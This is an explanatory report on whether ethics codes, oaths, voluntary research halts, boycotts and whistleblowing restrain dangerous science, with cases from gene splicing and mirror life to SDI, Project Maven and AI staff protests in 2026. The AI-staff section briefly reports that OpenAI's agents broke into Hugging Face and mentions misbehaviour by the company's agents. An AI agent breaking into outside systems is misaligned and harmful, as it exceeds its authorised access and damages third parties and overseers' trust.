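Most tests of whether codes change people's decisions come from business and computing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) examines the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

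Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, on matters such as collecting users' data or writing software to evade a test, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

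The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the page with the full code.

However, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, a test of one scenario could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for 11 tests makes detection harder. In the scenario about responsibility to report, 74% of participants who saw the code chose the more popular action, compared with 62% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, or a larger study might confirm it. The published results label the actions only A and B, so they do not show whether the more popular one was to report. The control group had also read about ethical standards, so the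 experiment does not show how a code compares with no reminder.

Earlier findings conflict. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions, and two that found no significant effect. Their own results suggest that examples may influence people more than principles do. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. None of them would have written software to evade tests, but the other students were more willing to. However, students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, the same self-selection that complicates the virginity pledge studies. Volkswagen's own engineers raised objections with managers but did not go to the authorities.

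### Swearing to be honest

Making a promise may affect people more than reading somebody else's rules. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* describes an experiment, led by Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University, with 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. They earned money from online tasks and then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35% tax. They could lie without repercussions, as Young explained for the British Psychological Society, so someone who earned $10 and reported $6 would pay $2.10 instead of $3.50.

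In an experiment on tax compliance, some participants took one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected, and a control group took none. Ten oaths significantly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 produced no significant improvement. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so it would be wise to test several wordings of a pledge for scientists.

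The size of this experiment is reassuring because an influential earlier finding on honesty was later discredited. In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues failed to reproduce the effect. The next year, outside analysts found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of the original experiments, on car insurance, and the journal retracted the paper.

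The tax game is very different from hazardous research. Participants faced temptation within minutes of taking the oath, had little money at stake and knew which answers were lies. A biologist might face temptation ten years after taking an oath, with her job at stake, while respected colleagues insist that the experiment is safe. The software scenarios are more similar because they involve an employer, but they measure only what people say they would do.

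### Two halts that ended

Voluntary halts provide more realistic evidence, because scientists gave up real experiments or plans. The following table compares three of them.

| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | Mirror life, since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it or agreed | 11 American scientists asked researchers worldwide to stop | 39 influenza researchers | 38 scientists made the call; nearly 100 people signed a later statement |
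| What they stopped or ruled out | Two kinds of experiment | Work to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Research aimed at creating a mirror organism |
| For how long | About seven months | 60 days at first, a year in the end | Until research shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| Who could check | Colleagues, informally | Colleagues, informally | Colleagues; for federally funded American work, also the government |
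| What followed | Federal guidelines | Federal funding rules | A US funding ban, but no binding global rule |

The gene-splicing halt is the best evidence that scientists can restrain themselves without compulsion. Researchers had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They could already do the experiments, and whoever did them first would win prestige. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the risks. Berg later wrote that everyone had complied. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so he could know only that no violation had come to light. But the field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could not have claimed credit for her results without exposing herself.

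The halt was also short. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines the following year. *Pathogen Security* explains that these applied to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took federal money for it, and that other institutions later adopted them. Scientists therefore relied on self-restraint alone for less than two years, and for most experiments, only for months.

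Even after the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research took effect, competition could tempt scientists to break them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material.

The bird flu pause was a weaker test of self-restraint because the people who wanted to do the research chose both its terms and when to end it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had also already made versions of the H5N1 virus that spread between mammals, and both men joined the pause after a public outcry. Journals published their studies during the pause. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over for countries that had settled their rules, while those working in the United States or with American money waited for new federal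 rules.

In 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of experiments on dangerous respiratory viruses, and in 2017 it allowed funding again under a new review system. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* reports that the 2026 policy replaces federal frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the new policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government ruled out paying for such work more than 13 years after the voluntary pause ended.

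### The promise not to create mirror life

Mirror organisms do not exist, and some scientists have called for a halt to work aimed at creating them. These scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise an organism built from mirror-image molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species, including humans. Some of the 38 scientists who signed the article had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

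"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to support it, and that governments consider further laws. It opposed new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses and cannot reproduce. It also suggested studying how immune systems respond to these molecules, so that scientists can test part of the paper's argument without building the bacteria.

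The call seems to have worked so far. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 reported in Think Global Health in the first half of 2025 that, to their team's knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. They campaign for the halt, but the field is so small that they are well placed to know.

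Supporters of the promise have given up little so far. The 2024 article estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists could probably make enough of the useful molecules in other ways. The geneticists of 1974, by contrast, gave up experiments they could already do. A scientist's promise today not to make mirror bacteria is therefore weak evidence of what she would do once she could make them.

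Support for a ban is also not universal. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports the views of professionals who would conduct or regulate mirror-life research. When asked whether work explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms should be prohibited at this stage, 27% were in favour, 31% were against and 42% were unsure. More than a third did not know how risky mirror life would be, though none thought it risk-free, and 80% wanted governments to start considering regulation. People who sign statements after a meeting on the dangers are probably more worried than their profession as a whole.

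The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that scientists and funders make voluntary commitments on mirror life and that negotiators draft an international code, as steps towards government action. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

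The American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars federal funding for it but not private funding. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The government encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight but does not require it.

Experts met again in Singapore in late September 2026. There is still no binding global ban, and scientists disagree about how early on the path to a mirror organism to draw the line. If regulators draw it late, somebody could do most of the dangerous work without crossing it. Drawing it early could obstruct useful medicine, a risk the UK government raised in its analysis.

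### What the protein designers promised

Researchers now use AI to design new proteins, some of which could be harmful. In 2024, after a safety summit in October 2023, leading protein designers made ten voluntary commitments, which *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* summarises. The commitments had 154 signatories by 15 March 2024, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and the number later passed 170.

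UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* quotes the signatories' promise to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm" or enable misuse. They did not agree to halt any particular research, so each scientist has to judge for herself what the promise covers. Someone who believes in her own project will rarely conclude that it is likely to do more harm than good.

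Two other promises are more concrete. Signatories of the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* must report worrying research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for biosecurity risks. An auditor could check the second promise against a laboratory's invoices. The promise to report is harder to check, because a lack of reports could mean that nobody saw anything to report or that nobody spoke up.

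There seems to be no public evidence on whether the signatories have kept their word. Nobody appears to have counted reports, checked DNA purchases or compared signatories with similar scientists who did not sign. The organisers have continued to work on the problem, and the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* of January 2025 produced recommendations for scientists, policy staff and funders. GeekWire noted that the early signatories included no researchers from Google DeepMind, which built the protein-structure program AlphaFold. This was an important gap, although Google had published AI commitments of its own.

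### Could frontier AI companies do the same?

A halt in frontier AI would be harder to keep than the halts on gene splicing and mirror life. Few laboratories could do the work in either of those fields, so the people involved could keep track of one another, but hundreds of people can work on a single frontier model. There are far fewer leading AI companies than AI researchers, so a halt might be easier to organise among companies if outsiders could see what each was doing.

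A clear line also helped, because a laboratory either has or has not created a mirror bacterium, even if scientists disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. California's computing threshold for frontier models is just as precise, but a company might build a dangerous model below it or a harmless one above it. A promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous, like the one Anthropic made, addresses the danger more directly, but there is no equally clear test for when a model has become dangerous.

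Biologists depend on grants and journals, so funders and editors can punish someone who ignores a halt. A Chinese scientist still created gene-edited babies in secret, which he revealed in 2018. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and they can profit from a discovery without publishing it. Chip makers have more power over them than journal editors do, but a halt would reduce chip sales.

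The biggest obstacle to a voluntary halt is probably what researchers lose by waiting. The geneticists lost some months, and the mirror-life researchers gave up an organism with few foreseeable uses. An AI company that stopped would lose revenue, delay benefits that many of its staff expect, and face the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

AI companies might realistically make a much narrower promise not to train models to help create mirror bacteria, and they would give up very little by making it. The American policy generally allows purely computational research, even when it aims to design new biological agents. The Straits Times reports that Amodei warned in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. The companies would also have to show that their general-purpose models could not provide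 the same help, which is much harder to establish than whether a laboratory has built an organism.

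## Boycotts and walkouts: does refusal slow a programme?

In 1974 almost every geneticist able to do certain experiments agreed to put them off, so there was almost nobody to replace them. A boycott is harder, because the programme's managers want to carry on and can recruit other people. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American scientists tried one against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, which critics called Star Wars.

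### The Star Wars pledge

The Pentagon's SDI office valued universities for their reputations as well as their research. In March 1985 James Ionson, who ran its science programme, told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. The president of MIT objected that officials were trying to use universities as political instruments.

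That May, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began a campaign at Cornell University against taking the money, as Physics Today reported in July. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman ran a similar campaign at the University of Illinois, and the two groups then circulated a joint petition.

*The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a case study for teaching ethics, reprints the full text of the pledge (Thomsen, 2018). The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme. They argued that no shield could reliably protect the population and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race. They also warned that successful open research might become classified. Taking up Ionson's point about prestige, they told researchers who opposed SDI that taking part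 would help to make it politically acceptable.

This promise named a single source of money, so a scientist could easily tell whether she was keeping it. It left her free to take other military grants, even for similar work. A few people went further than the pledge required. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, moved away from optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it, although his own funding came from the Air Force, not SDI.

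The pledge spread quickly. Petitions against SDI were circulating at about a dozen universities in August 1985, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses by October. In 1986 the organisers counted about 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers and 2,850 students and junior researchers as signatories. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* claims that the signatories included 21 Nobel laureates and nearly 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 physics departments.

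British scientists started their own version of the pledge in May 1986. By early November, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that had received it had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. But by that autumn Britain had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts. About £8 million of this went to government laboratories, which a pledge among university scientists could hardly affect. In December the American defence secretary assigned the British defence ministry another $10 million of work.

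### Ten proposals for every grant

Ionson said the American pledge would have no impact "whatsoever", because the vast majority of signatories worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. A spokesman added that early in 1986 the office had received some 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals and could fund only one in ten. Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The office had good reason to play down the boycott, but Gronlund also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

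With ten proposals for every grant, even a very large boycott would not have left money unspent. Suppose that 6,000 people would have applied without the pledge, and that it kept away half of them, regardless of ability. The office would have funded the best 300 of the remaining 3,000. Nearly all of those 300 would have ranked in about the top 10% of the original 6,000, whereas without the pledge the office would have funded the top 5%. The loss would have been more serious if the boycott had been concentrated among the strongest candidates. If nine in ten of the best 600 had refused, only 60 of them would have been left for 300 grants. The pledge was popular in the top physics departments, so some loss of quality is plausible, although many of those professors would never have applied.

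Ionson's claim about irrelevant fields is too sweeping. The shield would have needed enormously complex software, and *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* carries the names of eight people from Berkeley's computer science division, including the leading theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum. David Parnas, an expert on weapons software, gave up $1,000 a day when he resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make such a system trustworthy.

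Most signatories probably gave up much less. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* asks whether it is misleading for a graduate student to pledge not to take SDI funds if her supervisor's grant already pays for her research and she had no plans to apply for any. Others had more to lose. Defence Department money for university research was growing faster than money from other large federal sources, and by 1985 it almost matched the National Science Foundation's. According to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a report on Princeton, the organisers expected some signatories to suffer because other research money was getting tight. At Illinois, the director of an Army laboratory ordered his staff to stop collaborating with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, though he withdrew the order after criticism.

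The pledge also missed many of the people doing the research, who worked for government laboratories and defence contractors. Professors could refuse SDI grants and keep their jobs, but laboratory employees usually did not apply for grants, so for them promising to refuse SDI work was close to resigning. Critics at these institutions therefore chose a milder form of protest. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* describes an open letter that more than 1,600 of them, many of whom worked on SDI, sent to the Senate in June 1986. They asked for slower growth in SDI's budget, not an end to the research, and did not promise to stop work.

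### What happened to the budget

Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, October 1986) that he hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to reconsider it and would then scrap it. This was a more modest goal than shutting it down through a shortage of physicists. Congress did give SDI much less than the administration wanted. The following figures, in billions of dollars, come from Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987) and include the Energy Department's share. The percentages are calculated from them.

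| Fiscal year | Pentagon's plan before Reagan's speech | Request for SDI | Congress approved | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 19% |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 22% |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 35% |

Congress's cuts to the programme's budget requests grew as the boycott spread, but they began before it, with a 19% cut made in 1984 to the request for 1985. The large cut for 1987 was also partly due to the size of the request, which was 74% more than Congress had approved the year before. The programme's budget more than doubled in two years, but its growth slowed from 92% in 1986 to 14% in 1987, which is roughly what Kogut wanted.

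These cuts led managers to shelve space-based lasers and concentrate on one type of ground-based laser. By one congressional staff count, the programme had restructured or reduced almost half of its projects. SDI had enough people but too little money, so if the boycott slowed the programme noticeably, it did so by influencing the budget.

The boycott's influence on Congress is hard to separate from that of SDI's other problems. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Senator Sam Nunn blamed the programme's troubles on "the lack of a concept", because Reagan had promised a missile defence for the whole country, which most scientists and lawmakers thought unrealistic. *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* (Scribner) points to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's new reading of the treaty that limited missile defences. Congress also wanted to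 reduce the federal deficit, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 had raised doubts about any plan that depended on frequent launches.

The Senate was closely divided over SDI's funding. In May 1986, 49 senators signed a letter complaining that the programme's budget was growing faster than its technology. On 5 August the Senate voted 50–49 to set aside an amendment that would have cut the programme to $3.24 billion, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557*. One senator worried by what physicists in his state were saying could have changed that result, but there is no evidence that the pledge decided anyone's vote.

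The best testimony that the boycott had an effect comes from the programme's director, General James Abrahamson. In 1985 he dismissed his scientific opponents as a few diehards. A year later he said their campaign to sign people up was "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signatories on his side. This admission deserves more weight than his office's denials because it went against his interests. But he was talking about support for SDI, and did not say he lacked staff.

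The pledge had one political advantage over an ordinary petition because the SDI office had openly wanted eminent universities to help it impress Congress. The office could get a Princeton physicist's calculations from someone else, but a less distinguished department could not supply Princeton's reputation. The American Physical Society's related point about motive is that anyone who only wanted to refuse SDI money could have done so in silence. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* likewise treats the boycott as a social movement that crossed the boundary between science and politics.

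The pledge asked physicists to refuse money for SDI research, which went further than many of them would have gone. In a survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, commissioned by a group that opposed SDI, respondents rejected deployment by nearly two to one but favoured basic laboratory research by an even larger margin. The letter from the government and industrial laboratories was closer to the profession's view, and it reached the Senate without anyone refusing work. Scientists might therefore have had much the same influence by simply stating their opinion.

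### Google leaves Project Maven

Employees have a kind of power that the professors lacked, because their employer also needs them for other work. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war. The number of signatories later rose to about 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned over the contract.

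In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published AI principles promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, though it said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. The signatories made up only about 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and hardly any of them had resigned over the contract. But Google was competing fiercely for AI researchers, and it could keep the peace with staff by giving up Maven, which brought in very little of its revenue.

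A smaller group withheld its labour more directly that year. According to Bloomberg, nine Google engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive data on physically separate machines and would have helped the company win secret government work. A senior executive then postponed the feature. Nine people could delay it presumably because the job belonged to their team, and reassigning it would have taken time and provoked another argument.

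The Pentagon's Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Changing contractors may have delayed the programme, but there seems to be no public estimate of the delay. Google's employees got the company to withdraw, as they had asked, but did not prevent the military from getting the technology.

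Google removed the promise on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google had written the policy itself and was free to change it, as Anthropic was when it dropped its promise to pause. Staff had won the promise by protesting together while the contract was in the news, and Google withdrew it when they were no longer organised in the same way.

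### AI staff speak up in 2026

AI researchers who worry about frontier models have a harder request to make, because they want their employers to slow down their main business. So far, they have mostly addressed governments. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement AI staff launched in July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and later reached 1,386. It asks governments to act but contains no promise to refuse work, unlike the conditional walkout that another group had proposed in May.

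An employee can sign the statement and continue building the models she is worried about. This makes it a weak way to withhold labour, but probably explains part of its reach. Signatories of the 1986 letter from the weapons laboratories also kept their jobs and asked politicians to slow the work down. Staff who publicly criticise their employer's whole industry may still damage their careers.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He said he was leaving the AI industry, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and warned in posts on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, who stayed at the company, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

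Anthropic lost one researcher, and nobody has reported that any project stopped as a result. The political response was much larger. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes it as broader than the response to previous warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, and as including lawmakers who are not often forceful in debates about AI. Several Democratic senators called for new rules. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bipartisan bill.

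Coxon's resignation seems to have brought attention to existing legislative proposals more than it created new ones. Politicians were already alarmed because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. When Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI the week Coxon resigned, he asked about the break-in, not the resignation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists five proposals, at least four of which were under way before Coxon left. The fifth, a bill on AI agents, came out the same week, but its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as their reason.

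The companies' response is just as hard to attribute. In the same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported a California law on independent auditors, which the governor signed that Wednesday. The Korea Times links OpenAI's call to misbehaviour by the company's own agents and to fears that AI could accelerate its own development. On 12 September Amodei published his essay in favour of a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. One commentator thought Coxon's resignation had helped prompt the essay, though Amodei gave other reasons.

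President Trump dismissed the appeals on 14 September and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, and WLRN reported that the House was unlikely to do anything substantive in that time.

The Frontier Act, one of the pending bills, shows what a warning could achieve if Congress acted on it. Six members of the House introduced the bill in July. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension would stop everyone in the company at once, including anyone willing to replace a colleague who had resigned.

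Coxon and Hubinger may have been more persuasive together than either would have been alone. Coxon had given up his job and some of his pay, so it was hard to accuse him of merely repeating a fashionable opinion. Hubinger could still see what was happening inside Anthropic, and his support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But if other researchers resign too, fewer people like Hubinger will be left to confirm a warning from the inside.

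### Leverage over whom?

The four main cases differ in who took part, what they risked and what they wanted.

| | SDI boycott | Project Maven | *Pacing the Frontier* | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant staff | Nearly 60% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments, but few people in weapons laboratories | About 5% of the whole company | 1,386 people, who did not refuse work | One researcher |
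| Ease of replacement | High: ten proposals for each grant | High for the Pentagon, which found other contractors | Does not arise | Probably high |
| Cost to those who took part | Nothing for many, lost grants for some | Jobs for about a dozen, little for most | Possible damage to careers | His job and unvested equity |
| Main aim | To withhold labour and prestige, and persuade Congress | To make the employer withdraw | To persuade governments | To warn the public |

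The number of people mattered less than what the decision-maker stood to lose. SDI's managers could ignore thousands of professors who did not work for them, as long as Congress kept paying. Google gave way to a much smaller share of its staff because it needed their goodwill for its other products and could easily do without Maven.

None of these cases shows a programme that ran late because it could not find enough people. The Google air gap comes closest, but it was one security feature at one company. This supports the sceptics' view on replacement, at least for programmes with plenty of money and applicants. A boycott might still work in a field with very few specialists, or one where every employer faced the same refusal, since neither condition held in these cases.

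It also suggests that AI staff would have the most influence over decisions that cost their company little. A company might well drop a military contract or add an outside evaluator to keep its researchers. The researchers would need far more support to make it stop training frontier models, because those models bring in the money that pays their salaries and gives their shares value.

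## Who reports wrongdoing, and who stays silent

Refusal works only if many people refuse, but a few reports may be enough to expose a programme. Most people say they would report one, as most did in the 1958 poll that Rotblat cited. Psychologists have since compared what people say they would do with what they do.

### Ten minutes to decide

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave 149 students in Amsterdam a chance to report an unethical scientist. Each student met a formally dressed experimenter, who asked for the names of a few fellow students. He said he had recently isolated six people in Rome, unable to see or hear. All had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two asked him to stop. He now wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, but a university committee had not yet decided whether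 to approve it. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading the students they had named to take part, without mentioning the dangers.

He left her alone for three minutes to think. Then he took her to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the committee, and left again for seven minutes. She could write the message, refuse, or report the research as unethical by putting an anonymous form in the mailbox. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students at the university and asked what they would do and what the average student would do.

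| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What those 138 predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

Students who obeyed tended to say that the experimenter had asked them to, or that this was the task. Those who defied him said they would have felt responsible for the harm.

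Few people both refused and reported. Of the 26 students who refused to write the message, only five posted a form. The other nine reports came from students who had written the message as asked. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that many refusers thought refusing was the most moral thing they could do and paid little attention to anything else in the room. A scientist who resigns from a programme may likewise feel she has done enough and tell nobody what she saw.

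The students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported did not differ significantly on six personality traits, or in how they preferred to divide gains between themselves and others. Only 14 students reported, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. But it doesn't support the hope that a laboratory can rely on hiring people of good character.

Reporting was easier here than in most workplaces, because students only had to tick a box on a form, and nobody's career was at risk. However, the committee was already examining the research, so a student could reasonably have left the decision to its members. The danger was also much smaller than that of a pandemic, and people might be more willing to report something worse.

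Even a 9% reporting rate is far higher than Rotblat's scheme needs. If each insider independently had a 9% chance of reporting, a group of seven would have about an even chance of producing at least one report. But the students decided alone, whereas colleagues may all stay silent because they share the same fear.

### Real and imagined fraud

Employees also overestimate how readily they would report, though by less than the students did. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, surveyed 1,416 people at companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current employer, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

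To compare the groups, he scored a real report as 5 and a failure to report as 1. The average was 3.35 for imagined cases and 2.70 for real ones, so about 42% of the people with real suspicions had reported them. This figure relies on their own accounts, and mentioning a suspicion to a manager may have counted as reporting it.

Fear was more closely related to real decisions than to imagined ones. Oelrich asked about consequences at work, whether anyone would investigate properly, and whether the reporter's identity would stay confidential, so his scale measures distrust as well as fear of punishment. In real cases, the reporting score was 0.32 lower for each extra point on this five-point scale, and the share who reported was about eight percentage points lower. In imagined cases, the score was only 0.08 lower. In one of his alternative analyses there was almost no difference between real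 and imagined cases, so people may not underestimate the effect of fear by as much as this comparison implies.

Employees reported more often at companies with more measures against corruption, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and likely penalties for taking a bribe. In real cases, the reporting rate was about 15 percentage points higher for each extra measure. This is more encouraging than the experiment with software engineers, in which showing people a code made no detectable difference. But a survey cannot establish that the measures caused the reports. Someone who has reported a fraud is more likely to know that her company has a compliance officer, and Oelrich counted "I don't know" as a no. The measures did not seem to reduce fear.

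An earlier meta-analysis, *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. It found a different pattern, in which personal traits, the workplace and the kind of wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it.

Oelrich objects that the pooled studies used different designs and that data on several factors were missing for one of the two groups. He asked everyone nearly the same questions, which makes for a better comparison, though only 233 of his respondents described what they had done in a real case. Both studies suggest that a laboratory should be cautious about surveying staff on hypothetical dangers, because it would probably overestimate how many would report a real one and could misjudge what would stop staff from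 reporting it.

### Thirty people who spoke

Studies of known whistleblowers look at what people actually did when their jobs were at stake. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, spending 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive.

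Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one also includes cases with too little evidence to tell. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and at least four received death threats. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years in the 19 cases with a known end date. At least two-thirds of all the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before someone willing to report the problem discovers it, or after she reports it. Three years might be long enough for a laboratory to finish making a pathogen more transmissible.

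A sample made up only of whistleblowers cannot show that moral conviction makes people report wrongdoing. Suppose 10,000 employees discover wrongdoing, 8,700 of them are morally troubled by it, and 1% of both the troubled and the untroubled report it. Of the 100 whistleblowers, 87 will be morally troubled, even though conviction had no effect on whether anyone reported.

The sample may also understate the importance of fear, because it leaves out the people whom fear silenced. It may exaggerate how common retaliation is, since a sacking or a death threat helps to make a case famous. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably underrepresented, because journalists prefer stories about people they can name.

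Beri and Baker tried to reduce these problems. They compared each whistleblower's first report with her last, because whistleblowers often make several unsuccessful reports before one succeeds. They also looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet and used it when judging motives, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish as data. They compared what different people said about each case to guard against flattering accounts.

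They also checked their results against studies that did not select famous cases. One was *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, which covered 26 whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. The 26 most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, although the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. This makes it more plausible that moral motives are common among whistleblowers. But all 26 had spoken up, so the study cannot show how whistleblowers differ from colleagues who stay silent.

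### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Economists have avoided part of this problem by starting with frauds and asking who revealed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with revealing 19% of them, industry regulators with 16%, and the media and auditors with 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, revealed only 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the law in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

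Rewards seem to have influenced who came forward. An employee who exposes a fraud against the government, such as false billing for health care, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. No such reward was available for exposing most other corporate frauds in the period. Dyck and colleagues found that the rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud in general. The hope of a better reputation explained little about who came forward, except for journalists in large cases.

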